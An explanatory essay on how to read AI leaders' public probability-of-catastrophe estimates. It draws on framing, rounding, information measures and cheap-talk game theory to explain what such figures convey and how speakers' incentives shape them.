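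Suppose someone's support for "AI catastrophe" is 1 and their support for "no catastrophe" is 9. They will say 10%. If an interviewer mentions engineered pandemics, autonomous weapons and rogue AI systems, and this doubles the support for catastrophe, the answer becomes 2/11, or about 18%. If the interviewer instead mentions regulation and advances in safety research, and this doubles the support for "no catastrophe", the answer becomes 1/19, or about 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that an interviewer can change the answer without saying anything false or new.

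People can even judge an event more likely when it is limited to one named cause. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that people gave a higher probability to a California earthquake causing a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people than to such a flood anywhere in North America. Grace's question about control also names one cause, loss of control, and may have affected her respondents in the same way.

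People's estimates also depend on how many possibilities a question seems to offer. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* explains this with an example from Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich. Someone who knows nothing about next week's weather is asked how likely it is that Sunday will be the hottest day. They may start from 1/2 if they think of two possibilities, that Sunday is the hottest or that it isn't, but they will start from 1/7 if they think of the seven days. A small change in wording can move them from one starting point to the other.

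Fox and Robert Clemen called this partition dependence in 2005. In five studies, they found that people shift their probabilities toward an equal share for each category they are given. People who knew more about the subject did this less, but even leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities, still did it.

Fox and Clemen discuss an older experiment that gives an idea of the size of the effect. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a list of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each was the cause. People attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw a shorter list. Because "all other problems" now included the removed categories, its share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%.

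Partition dependence would also explain an oddity in Grace's results. The mean was 16.2% on the basic question but 9.0% for "extremely bad" on the five-outcome question. The lower figure is odd because the five-outcome question assumed that very advanced AI would arrive, and "extremely bad" seems at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment. But an equal share is 50% when the choice is between extinction and no extinction, and only 20% when there are five outcomes. The medians were the same, so the difference comes from people who gave higher estimates.

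Anchoring, the pull of a number that someone has just heard, may be the easiest of these effects to produce in an interview. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in 1974 by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asking them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65, although the wheel's number was irrelevant to the question. Being influenced by a well-informed person's number is more reasonable, but the listener then learns less from the answer, because it partly repeats that number.

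### A structured procedure and a live interview

Researchers who need probabilities from experts have developed procedures to limit these effects. One of them is the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and their colleagues developed it in Australia. For a single probability it works roughly as follows:

1. A facilitator writes a question that leaves no doubt about the event, the deadline and any conditions, and recruits a varied group of experts.
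2. Each expert studies the evidence and answers alone, giving the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then a best estimate. Considering both extremes first makes it harder to settle on the first number that comes to mind.
3. The facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names. The experts compare their evidence and check that they understood the question in the same way, but they don't have to agree.
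4. Each expert privately gives a second set of estimates.
5. The facilitator combines these, usually by averaging them.

The facilitator can also include test questions whose answers are known or soon will be, and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk analysis at Delft, built his elicitation method around such questions. They can reveal that an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time, though they can't show whether the expert is right about extinction.

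None of this removes the effects of wording, since the facilitator still has to choose some wording. But the facilitator can ask the same question in percent and in odds, point out any inconsistency, and let the expert decide which answer to keep.

Expert elicitation has traditionally taken the form of a face-to-face interview (Cruickshank, 2018, *Does the Elicitation Mode Matter?*), so asking in person is not the problem. A stage interview differs from formal elicitation in what the interviewer prepares and how much time the expert gets. When Axios asked Amodei for his p(doom) on stage, he had a few seconds to choose an event, a period and a number in front of an audience. Nobody had asked him for the lowest and highest values he found plausible, and nobody will score his answer.

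When an interviewer doesn't define the event, readers supply their own definition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Amodei's 10–25% estimate as a sign that company leaders recognize the threat from misaligned AI, but his estimate also covered misuse and conflict between people.

Interviews with other researchers have the same gaps. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) mentions that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% in an interview, with no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A facilitator would have asked Irving for a date and Williams how likely he thinks regulation or a slowdown is, because his 70% can't be turned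 into an overall estimate without that probability.

Often the leader has also already heard someone else's estimate. Fridman mentioned his own 10% in his conversation with Pichai, and Musk gave his estimate by agreeing with Hinton's. By 2025 any AI leader would have heard figures between 10% and 25% many times, so those figures could anchor an answer even if the interviewer didn't mention one.

An interviewer could use some of the procedure. If Axios had asked Amodei to divide 100% among the five outcomes in Grace's survey, he would have had to give a probability for the middling futures he left out of his 25% and 75%.

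## What do round numbers and wide ranges tell us?

The answer is usually a round number, however an interviewer words the question. The online table of p(doom) values that misdates Legg's estimate lists 39 people, and only Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who said 12%, gives a figure between 1% and 99% that is not a multiple of five.

The AI researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey wrote their answers in a blank space, and they rounded too. On the basic question about extinction, the median was 5%, so at least half of them answered 5% or less. Another 47% answered 10% or more, which leaves at most about 3% who answered 6% to 9%. It would be strange if so few held beliefs in that gap, so most answers of 5% or 10% probably stand for a range of nearby beliefs, and they are less informative the wider that range is.

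### Why answers pile up on 5, 10, 20, 25 and 50

Round numbers are easier to say and remember. *Psychological AI*, a paper on designing algorithms, notes that people often give the time to the nearest 5 or 15 minutes even when they are looking at a digital watch. It also describes an experiment in which people read news articles with either exact or rounded figures, such as 28,752 or 30,000 transfer students. When recalling the figures later, people who had read the rounded ones came closer to the exact values, on average, than people who had read the exact values.

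A round number can also mean that the speaker has no more precise belief to report, and 50% is the best-known example. Surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, get suspiciously many answers of 50%. *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and De Bruin, 1999) reported two studies that traced the excess to people who use "fifty-fifty" to say that they have no idea. The excess disappeared when respondents were given a list of possible answers instead of an open question. *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys* (Gouret, 2016) used a different method and found that most answers of 50%, and many at other multiples of ten, were grossly rounded.

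An estimate that looks definite can be based on a vague 50%. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who began warning about AI that year, put the probability of catastrophe at "around, like, 20 per cent". He based this partly on a 50% chance that AI reaches human level within a decade and a better than even chance that AI or people then turn the technology against humanity. If either of those figures was a way of saying "I don't know", the 20% is less definite than it sounds.

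Until recently, researchers mostly had to guess why people round. In *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, Dovern and Glas (2025) asked German households why they had rounded. The households had divided 100% probability among possible inflation rates for the coming year, and 92% had used only multiples of five. Of the 2,174 that then explained their rounding, 41% said the round numbers were their actual expectations, 24% said they wanted to simplify the answer, and only 14% said they had been uncertain.

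The 14% who blamed uncertainty had not spread their probabilities more widely than the others. Households that rounded more did tend to be more uncertain overall, but Dovern and Glas cite earlier work that found the opposite among professional forecasters. The suggested explanation is that professionals who round rely more on judgement, which makes them overconfident. AI leaders are probably more like the professionals than the households, so a leader's round number is not a reliable sign of modesty.

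The setting also affects how much people round. In *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones*, people answering by voice gave more numbers ending in 0 or 5 than people answering by text, whether the interviewer was human or automated. *Video in Survey Interviews* found that more people rounded at least once in a live video interview than in a web survey or when the interviewer's questions were recorded. Both experiments used factual questions, such as how many apps people had on their phones, but the most likely explanation is that people round more when they have less time to think, and a guest on a stage has very little time.

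### Working out how much someone rounds

In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari suggested using a person's answers to many questions to infer how they round. They studied the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey that asks older Americans for the percent chance of many events. Someone who answers 10, 40 and 70 is probably rounding to the nearest ten, so their 40 should count as anything from 35 to 45. Someone who has also answered 3 and 62 is using a finer scale.

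*Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) extended the method to seven waves of the survey, with an average of 107 answers per person. One question was about the chance of an economic depression in the US within ten years. Of the responses, 23% were exactly 50%, and 1.2% were not multiples of five. The answers 25 and 75 together were more common than the eight other numbers ending in five combined, perhaps because people think of them as "one in four" and "three in four".

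About half the respondents also rounded less coarsely near the ends of the scale than in the middle, so the economists estimate each person's rounding separately for the two regions. In their example, a person answers four questions about money with 5, 30, 60 and 85. The 5 and the 85 suggest rounding to the nearest five near the ends, so the economists treat the 5 as a range from 2.5 to 7.5. The 30 and the 60 suggest rounding to the nearest ten in the middle, so they treat the 30 as a range from 25 to 35. These habits were fairly stable. From one wave to the next, about 80% of people stayed in the same rounding category or moved to an adjacent one.

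AI leaders have given too few public probabilities of catastrophe to establish anyone's rounding habits, but the method still shows why round numbers shouldn't be compared too closely. In 2023 Amodei said "maybe 10% or 20%", and in 2025 he said 25% against 75%. If he was rounding to the nearest ten the first time, his belief could have been anywhere from 5 to 25%. If he was thinking in quarters the second time, it could have been anywhere from about 12 to 38%. These ranges overlap, so his belief might have risen sharply or not at all, even if he had the same event in mind both times.

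It would be easier to ask people what they mean by their numbers. In 2016 the three economists asked about 1,300 older Americans for their chance of developing dementia. They then asked whether the number was exact or rounded, and let those who had rounded give a range instead. Nearly half had a range in mind, typically about 20 percentage points wide. Around 30% of these people gave a range that did not include their first answer. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people for their chance of dying in the next ten years, and then whether they had given a good estimate or did not know. An interviewer could put either follow-up question to an AI leader in a few seconds.

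### How much accuracy does rounding lose?

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. Their written report to President Kennedy called it "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) use this story to show the danger of replacing numbers with words. They then measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are expressed less precisely, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in a geopolitical forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015.

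They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins, moved each forecast to the middle of its bin, and checked how much worse the Brier scores became. Seven bins correspond roughly to a vocabulary running from "remote" to "almost certain", three to low, medium and high confidence, and two to saying only whether something is likely.

| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
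| All | 1.9% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their original scores were so good. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and it does not happen. Her error is 0.01² = 0.0001. Rounding to seven bins changes her 1% to about 7%, which raises the error to 0.0051, about fifty times as much, although both errors are small. A few questions also raised the average losses. On the median question, superforecasters lost 10% with seven bins and 142% with two, which is still far more than other people lost. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, complained to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that coarse scales throw away the beliefs of "the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters".

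Rounding reduced accuracy most in the range where most p(doom) figures from AI leaders lie. When Friedman and colleagues rounded only the superforecasters' estimates between 0 and 14%, the scores became 86% worse on average. Rounding their estimates near 50% made the scores less than 2% worse. For the whole group, rounding the low estimates made the average score 3.4% worse but slightly improved the median, which means that for many people, distinguishing between, say, 3% and 8% added little accuracy.

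The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 probability bins. One hour of training in probability helped people make finer distinctions, and people who answered more questions did better, though this may be partly because they supplied more data. Education and numeracy made almost no difference once the researchers controlled for forecasting skill. Someone who knows a lot about AI may therefore not mean anything different by 10% than by 15%.

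None of this shows that the second digit of a leader's estimate is informative. The tournament's forecasters had each made at least 25 predictions in a year, on average 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues say that their data can't show how valuable precision is in forecasts over several years. We have even less reason to assume that someone who gives a single probability about the fate of humanity can make distinctions as fine as a superforecaster's. If Amodei had said 23% instead of 25%, listeners would have had no evidence that the added precision meant anything.

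Studies of stock analysts link round numbers to poor information more directly. Don Herrmann and Wayne Thomas reported in 2005 that analysts' forecasts of earnings per share end in a zero or a five far more often than actual earnings do. Analysts who rounded were less well informed and made less accurate forecasts. Patricia Dechow and Haifeng You found in 2012 that analysts round more for companies that bring less business to the analysts' employers, which suggests that they put less work into those forecasts.

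Rounding can help an investor judge how careful an analyst is, because some analysts round and others don't. Nearly everyone rounds p(doom), so a round number does little to separate careful speakers from careless ones. An unrounded number doesn't prove care either. Christiano's 22% and 46% came from adding up the parts of his breakdown. The extra digits make the sums easier to follow but, as he warned readers, don't make his beliefs any more exact.

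### Counting the bits

We can measure in bits how much information a vague estimate loses. Suppose that before a leader speaks, a listener thinks the leader's belief could lie anywhere from 0.1% to 100%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Equal distances on this scale represent equal ratios, so the listener thinks a belief between 1% and 2% is as likely as one between 20% and 40%. The range from 0.1% to 100% spans about 9.97 doublings.

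The leader says "10 to 25%". Taken literally, this limits the belief to a stretch of 1.32 doublings, because 25 is 2.5 times 10 and the base-2 logarithm of 2.5 is 1.32. The information is the base-2 logarithm of the old width divided by the new one:

log₂(9.97 / 1.32) ≈ 2.9 bits

Suppose this leader would say "10 to 25%" for any belief from 3 to 50%, because that answer is familiar. The range from 3 to 50% spans 4.06 doublings, so the statement gives only log₂(9.97 / 4.06) ≈ 1.3 bits. More than half of the information is lost, even though the leader has not lied. The next table shows the same calculation for other kinds of statement.

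| Statement | Beliefs that would lead to it | Bits about the belief |
|---|---|---|
| "10%", lightly rounded | 7–14% | 3.3 |
| "10 to 25%", literal | 10–25% | 2.9 |
| "10%", meaning roughly that size | 3–30% | 1.6 |
| "More than 10%", literal | 10–100% | 1.6 |
| "10 to 25%", loose | 3–50% | 1.3 |
| "More like 10% than 1%", literal | about 3.2–100% | 1.0 |
| "0 to 10%", literal | 0.1–10% | 0.6 |
| "Above zero" | 0.1–100% | 0 |

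The bands in the second column are assumptions, and nobody has measured them for any AI leader. Still, they show that how loosely someone speaks can matter more than whether they give a single number or a range. A lightly rounded "10%" carries twice as many bits as a "10%" that means only "somewhere around there". For comparison, the average superforecaster could reliably use 11.3 bins, and choosing among that many equally likely bins gives about 3.5 bits.

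The results also depend on what the listener expected. If the listener had considered every percentage from 0 to 100 equally likely, "more than 10%" would give only 0.15 bits, because about 90% of the scale lies above 10%. If the listener had allowed for beliefs as low as one in a million, every band in the table that does not reach down to 0.1% would give exactly one more bit. A listener who was already 60% sure that the leader's belief lay between 10 and 25% would learn only 0.7 bits from hearing the leader say so. By 2026 many people following AI would be in roughly that position.

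All of these bits are about the leader's belief. The better the leader's evidence, the more of these bits are also about the danger.

### What a range can mean

Speakers use ranges such as "10 to 25%" for several purposes, not only to give a margin of error. Some people have an imprecise belief, like the respondents who couldn't narrow down their chance of dementia. If someone thinks every value between 10 and 25% is equally plausible, Friedman and colleagues' reasoning implies that a listener who needs one number can use the midpoint, 17.5%.

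The midpoint makes less sense if the two ends refer to different events. Someone might put extinction at 10% and any civilization-scale catastrophe at 25%, then report both as "10 to 25%". Even if both numbers were exact, the midpoint of 17.5% wouldn't be the probability of either event. Amodei's range covered several kinds of catastrophe, so part of its width may come from uncertainty about what to count.

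A range may also combine estimates formed in different ways. In 2024 Hinton put the risk at more than 50% based only on his own judgment, but at 10 to 20% after taking other people's views into account. The difference comes from how he formed each estimate, not from rounding. The first figure is better for averaging many experts' opinions, since the second already includes some of those experts' views. The second is a better guide to what Hinton would bet.

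The online table lists Holden Karnofsky, a former executive director of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, at 10 to 90%. In 2022 he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone highly confident that an AI takeover would or would not happen, assuming that powerful AI arrived soon. He counted odds under 10% or over 90% as "highly confident". The range therefore describes which opinions he considered reasonable, and his own probability could be anywhere within it.

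Finally, some speakers may prefer a wide range because it is harder for events or critics to contradict. Mann's "0 to 10%" includes both no chance of disaster and a one-in-ten chance, so a listener can't tell from it which end he would act on.

### What "more than 10%" leaves open

Hubinger's "more than 10%" gives a minimum but no maximum. In ordinary conversation, though, people usually give the highest minimum they are comfortable with. Someone with four children can truthfully say "more than one", but listeners would feel misled. Similarly, if Hubinger had believed 60%, he would probably have said "more than half". If he would have switched to "more than 20%" once his belief passed 20%, his statement implies a belief between 10% and 20%, and the information in it rises from 1.6 bits to 3.3.

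This inference works only if he was trying to be as informative as possible. He may instead have picked 10% because it was high enough to make his point, or because he thought more of his colleagues would accept it. In either case, the floor is what he was willing to defend in public, and his own estimate could be much higher.

### Beliefs below 1%

Whole percentages are precise enough for probabilities near 50% but far too coarse for those near zero. An answer of 50 covers beliefs from 49.5 to 50.5%, which are practically the same. An answer of 1 covers beliefs from 0.5 to 1.5%, and the highest of these is three times the lowest. An answer of 0 covers everything below 0.5%, so someone who puts the probability at one in 300 gives the same answer as someone who puts it at one in 300 million.

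Many informed people have estimates in that region. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, so at least half of them would have had to answer 0 on a whole-percent scale. Among their actual nonzero answers, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest.

People can misstate a small probability by overstating it as well as by rounding it to 0. In the dementia study, those who had an exact probability in mind tended to overstate it at first if it was very small. Similarly, an AI leader on stage who believes the probability is 0.3% may feel that "1%" or "very low" is the only sensible reply, because "zero" sounds complacent and "0.3%" sounds absurdly precise. Asking for odds would avoid this problem, but it may also lead to lower answers, as it seems to have done with the graduates.

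A listener also shouldn't take "zero" to mean impossible. Nearly a fifth of the forecasts that Friedman and colleagues studied were exactly 0% or 100%. One of their checks used a scoring rule that gives an infinite penalty when an event that was called impossible happens, so they had to change these forecasts to 1% and 99%.

### Is 10% shorthand for "nobody knows"?

After Hubinger's post, Axios suggested that when AI researchers put p(doom) at 10%, they may only be expressing deep uncertainty about a technology without precedent. On this reading, they use 10% the way people used "fifty-fifty" in Fischhoff and De Bruin's studies. Someone with no idea whether AI will end in catastrophe might choose 10% because 50% sounds like a prediction and 1% sounds dismissive.

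Axios did not name anyone who uses the number this way, but some of the leaders' remarks are consistent with it. Legg, for instance, gave both 5% and 50% in the same answer. The cluster of survey answers at 5% and 10% is also consistent with it, though rounding would produce the same cluster.

Christiano's statement on the podcast is harder to explain as shorthand. He contrasted a 10% risk with a 1% risk, which would be pointless if 10% just meant "I don't know." He also gave a different answer for a world in which labs race ahead without precautions. A number that changes with the conditions expresses more than general ignorance. An interviewer could test any leader's figure the same way, by asking what it would be if labs stopped for five years, or if a promising safety method failed. A leader who answers 10% every time is probably using the figure as shorthand.

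Even if Axios is right, the public shouldn't necessarily find the number less alarming. Axios imagined Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Few people would feel better about boarding if she explained that she only meant she was enormously uncertain. A subjective probability is supposed to include the speaker's uncertainty already. Someone who doesn't know whether a new aircraft is safe, and would accept a bet at nine to one, believes 10% in the same sense as someone who reached that estimate by studying a thousand test flights. But one good test could completely change the first person's estimate, while it would hardly move the second person's.

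## What can listeners learn from a speaker who has a stake?

Rounding and vague wording lose information even when the speaker has nothing to gain from the answer. AI leaders have a lot to gain or lose, and people disagree about whether this raises or lowers their estimates. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings help sell AI, whether or not the people giving them intend that. Coxon thinks the leaders understate the danger, and The Washington Times (2026) quotes him saying that he hears executives express fear in private.

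Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and listeners cannot verify it. A p(doom) given in an interview fits this description well. Economists have found that some cheap talk can be believable even when the speaker has a stake. How much depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's.

### The Crawford–Sobel model

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model. A speaker knows something that a listener does not, and the listener has to act on what the speaker says. In the simplest version, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants to choose an action equal to the truth, while the speaker wants the action to be higher than the truth by a fixed amount b, called the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the action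 taken and the action that side wanted. Both sides know b.

Suppose b is 0.05 and the listener takes exact numbers at face value. A speaker who sees 0.30 will say 0.35, because that produces the action she wants. A listener who expects this will subtract 0.05 from whatever he hears. She will then say 0.40 instead, and he will subtract more, so exact numbers can't stay believable.

Ranges can. The speaker says only which range the truth is in, and the listener acts on the middle of that range. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives the ranges roughly as follows:

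1. A speaker who sees a truth exactly on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between the two messages. Otherwise speakers just to one side of the border would prefer to send the wrong one.
2. She is indifferent when the action she wants, which is the border plus b, lies halfway between the middles of the two ranges.
3. This happens only if each range is wider than the one below it by 4b.
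4. If there are N ranges and the lowest has width w, the widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b. They have to fill the whole scale, so this sum equals 1. Since w must be above zero, N ranges are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the speaker can send at most three distinguishable messages. The lowest range has a width of (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, and each higher range is 0.2 wider than the one below it. The cut-offs are therefore at about 0.13 and 0.47, and the listener acts on 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73.

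The next table repeats the calculation for other biases. The last column gives the average number of bits the listener receives. *Cheap talk and strategic communication* (Heller, 2026) also uses this measure.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Cut-offs | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 2.6 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 1.4 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.9 |
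| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0 |

At a bias of 0.25, two ranges would make the left side of the formula exactly 1, so the lower range would have zero width. The speaker then has only one message, and the listener learns nothing from it.

These are upper limits, because a "babbling" outcome is possible at any bias, as Dean (2017) points out in *Cheap Talk*. If the listener ignores everything, the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful, and so the listener is right to ignore it. Dean adds that the choice of words doesn't matter, and the speaker could use the names of football teams as long as the listener knew which range each one stood for.

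The bias doesn't help the speaker, because a listener who knows about it corrects for it. His action is then right on average, and she never gets the extra 0.05. Both lose accuracy, and both would be better off if she could commit to telling the truth.

### Why vague messages can be believable

Vagueness keeps the speaker honest by making small exaggerations impossible. A speaker with a bias of 0.05 who sees that the true value is 0.40 wants the listener to act on 0.45. If she could report exact numbers, she would shade hers upward a little. With three messages, she can exaggerate only by claiming that the value is in the top range. The listener would then act on 0.73, which is 0.28 above her target. The honest message leads the listener to act on 0.30, which is only 0.15 below her target, so she tells the truth.

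Dividing the middle range at 0.30 would give speakers a reason to overstate their estimates again. Anyone who saw a value between 0.25 and 0.30 would do better by claiming to be in the upper half, so the listener could no longer trust the distinction.

This helps explain why institutions with known interests often speak in broad terms. In the 1980s Jeremy Stein applied the model to the Federal Reserve's statements about future monetary policy and found that they could be credible but not fully precise. *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) shows that the coarse categories brokerages use to rate stocks can arise in the same way. Even apart from rounding, an AI leader's "10 to 25%" may therefore be about as precise an estimate as listeners have reason to believe. If a leader with a known stake said 17.3%, listeners should not treat the extra digits as information.

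The ranges are also narrowest at the low end when the speaker wants the listener to act on a high number, because she gains nothing by pretending that the truth is very low. If she wants the listener to act on a low number, the ranges are narrowest at the high end.

### How well does the model fit AI leaders?

It fits only loosely. Crawford and Sobel's speaker knows the truth, while an AI leader knows only his own belief, which may be wrong.

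Values from 0 to 100% are also not all equally likely. Suppose listeners are sure that a leader's p(doom) is between 0 and 30%, and that he wants them to act as if it were five percentage points higher. Five points is a sixth of that range, so b is effectively 0.17 and only two messages are possible, "below 5%" and "5 to 30%". A message then carries about 0.65 bits on average. The same five-point bias allowed three messages when beliefs could lie anywhere up to 100%. The more an audience already knows about a leader's belief, the more a given bias limits what he can add.

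The model also assumes that listeners know the bias and correct for it. Many people who see a headline about p(doom) will take the number literally, so exaggeration works on them. Leaders may also be reluctant to lie, because they dislike it or worry that colleagues will contradict them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and information that speakers can hide but not falsify at the other. Leaders are probably somewhere in between, and can convey more than the table suggests.

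Listeners can also learn more from a speaker when her messages sometimes get garbled. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, add random transmission errors to the model and find that some information can get through even at biases between 0.25 and 0.5. A listener who hears a low message allows for the chance that it is an error and chooses a slightly higher action. The speaker wanted a higher action anyway, so she has less reason to exaggerate. The gains are small, though. In their worked example with a bias of 0.1, replacing one message in 126 with a random one cuts the listener's expected loss by about 3%. Journalists' mistakes about p(doom) are unlikely to be random in the way the model requires.

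The assumption that the speaker has a single, known bias fits AI leaders worst, because people disagree about what an AI leader's bias is and each leader has more than one audience.

### When listeners don't know the speaker's stake

Morgan and Stocken studied stock analysts whose motives investors can't observe. Some analysts want only to inform investors, while others gain if the share price rises. Any doubt about which kind is speaking makes it impossible for even an honest analyst to reveal everything. Under certain conditions, honest analysts can credibly pass on bad news about a company, but never good news. An analyst who wanted a higher price would not invent bad news, whereas good news could come from either kind.

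Wang, a finance researcher at the University of Illinois at Chicago, found a similar pattern in actual recommendations. Analysts whose firms had business ties to a company differed from other analysts only in the "Strong Buy" category. When a firm had underwritten a company's shares, its analysts' recommendations also did worse when there was more uncertainty about the company. If the same holds for AI, where uncertainty is very high, a leader's stake could have a large effect on his estimate.

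The investors in Morgan and Stocken's model at least knew which way a biased analyst would lean, but people listening to an AI leader often don't. With the range from 0 to 30%, the cut-off is at 5% if the leader wants listeners to act as if his belief were five points higher, and at 25% if he wants them to act as if it were five points lower.

| Leader's figure | Listener's best guess if he leans upward | Listener's best guess if he leans downward |
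|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 28% | 17.5% | 27.5% |

The figure of 2% is precise if the leader is known to prefer high numbers. If he is known to prefer low ones, listeners can infer only that his actual estimate is below 25%, and their best guess is five times as high. Someone who suspects hype should trust low figures more than high ones, and someone who suspects reassurance should do the opposite. A listener who suspects both motives can't fully trust low or high figures.

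### Several audiences at once

Axios observed of the September 2026 panic that lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people are now asking about the same estimates. A leader who gives an estimate is speaking to all of them, as well as to the researchers he hopes to hire and the companies he hopes to sell to.

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, analyzed what happens when one statement reaches two audiences. The speaker knows which of two situations is true. Each audience believes him only if, in both situations, he would do at least as well by telling the truth as by lying. When he speaks in public, he adds up his gains and losses from the two audiences.

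Suppose an AI leader wants regulators to think the danger is low and safety-minded recruits to think it is high. This table uses invented numbers to show what he gains by telling each group the truth instead of lying to it.

| Audience | If the danger is low | If the danger is high |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators alone | +3 | −1 |
| Recruits alone | −1 | +3 |
| Both, in public | +2 | +2 |

In a private meeting with regulators, an AI leader would lie if the danger were high, so they can't believe him when he says it is low. Recruits can't believe him when he says it is high, because he would tell them that in private even if it were low. In public, he does better by telling the truth in both situations, so both groups can believe him. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their example is a company that wants investors to think its profits are high and its union to think they are low.

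A second audience can also make a leader less honest with the first. Suppose the leader gains 1 from telling recruits the truth in private when the danger is low and 3 when it is high, but lying to regulators about a high danger is worth 5. Telling the truth in public about a high danger then leaves the leader worse off by 2, so the leader lies, and the recruits lose the honest answer they would have heard in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov tested the idea in a laboratory and found clear evidence that adding another audience changes communication between the speaker and a listener.

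In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a speaker who would be honest with each group in private would also be honest in public. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that this rule no longer holds when there are three possible situations instead of two. The probability of an AI catastrophe could take any of many values, so it would be unwise to rely on the rule here.

To apply this to AI leaders, we need to know whether each audience rewards higher or lower estimates. Critics who think the leaders exaggerate usually focus on investors. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) says that predictions of disaster generate press coverage and impress investors. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) thinks they also help companies avoid questions about harms that AI is already causing. But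 she notes that AI stocks fell in the days when Altman, Amodei and Musk were calling for a slowdown, which doesn't fit well with the view that predicting disaster is good for business. Each audience could plausibly reward either a higher or a lower estimate.

| Audience | Reason to give a higher number | Reason to give a lower number |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | a dangerous technology sounds powerful and valuable | a risk of disaster brings a risk of lawsuits, strict laws or a forced pause |
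| Regulators | a worried company seems fit to help write the rules, and present harms get less attention | a high risk is an argument for restricting the company |
| Recruits | researchers who care about safety want an employer who takes it seriously | others don't want to work on something that might kill people |
| Customers | a system that could end civilization can surely handle office work | businesses want products that are safe and predictable |
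| The public | admitting danger seems honest and attracts attention | fear can turn into opposition |

Regulators and customers seem to give AI leaders more reason to state a lower probability than a higher one, at least when the company expects to be regulated whatever it says. It is harder to tell which direction investors and recruits push the estimate. The incentives also differ between companies, since a company known for safety loses less by sounding worried than one that sells mainly to cautious businesses, so there is probably no single figure for the bias of AI leaders.

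### Wanting to look well informed

Even a leader who didn't care what these audiences did would probably care whether they thought he knew what he was talking about. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert whose only aim is to look well informed. Listeners hear her report, later find out what happened, and then judge how good her information was. In almost every version of the model, she doesn't report honestly.

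Their simplest version allows only two outcomes and two reports. Suppose everyone starts with a 10% probability of disaster, and the expert privately sees a sign that points the right way 70% of the time. If the sign points to disaster, her probability rises to about 21%. She is still more likely to be proved right if she reports that the sign was reassuring, so she does. Her listeners learn nothing, because she would have given the same report if the sign had been reassuring.

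In most of Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, experts shift their reports toward what listeners already expect, because an extreme report seems to come from bad information. In the exception, experts know how good they are and listeners expect them to state their beliefs honestly. Able experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs, so an expert who wants to look able will exaggerate.

AI leaders could shift their public estimates toward the consensus or away from it. Among people who follow the subject, 10 to 25% is now the expected answer. A leader who privately believes 2% or 60% would have to explain himself if he said so, but he won't look foolish if he gives a number in the expected range. But a leader whose reputation rests on having seen the power of AI before everyone else may want to sound bolder than his peers.

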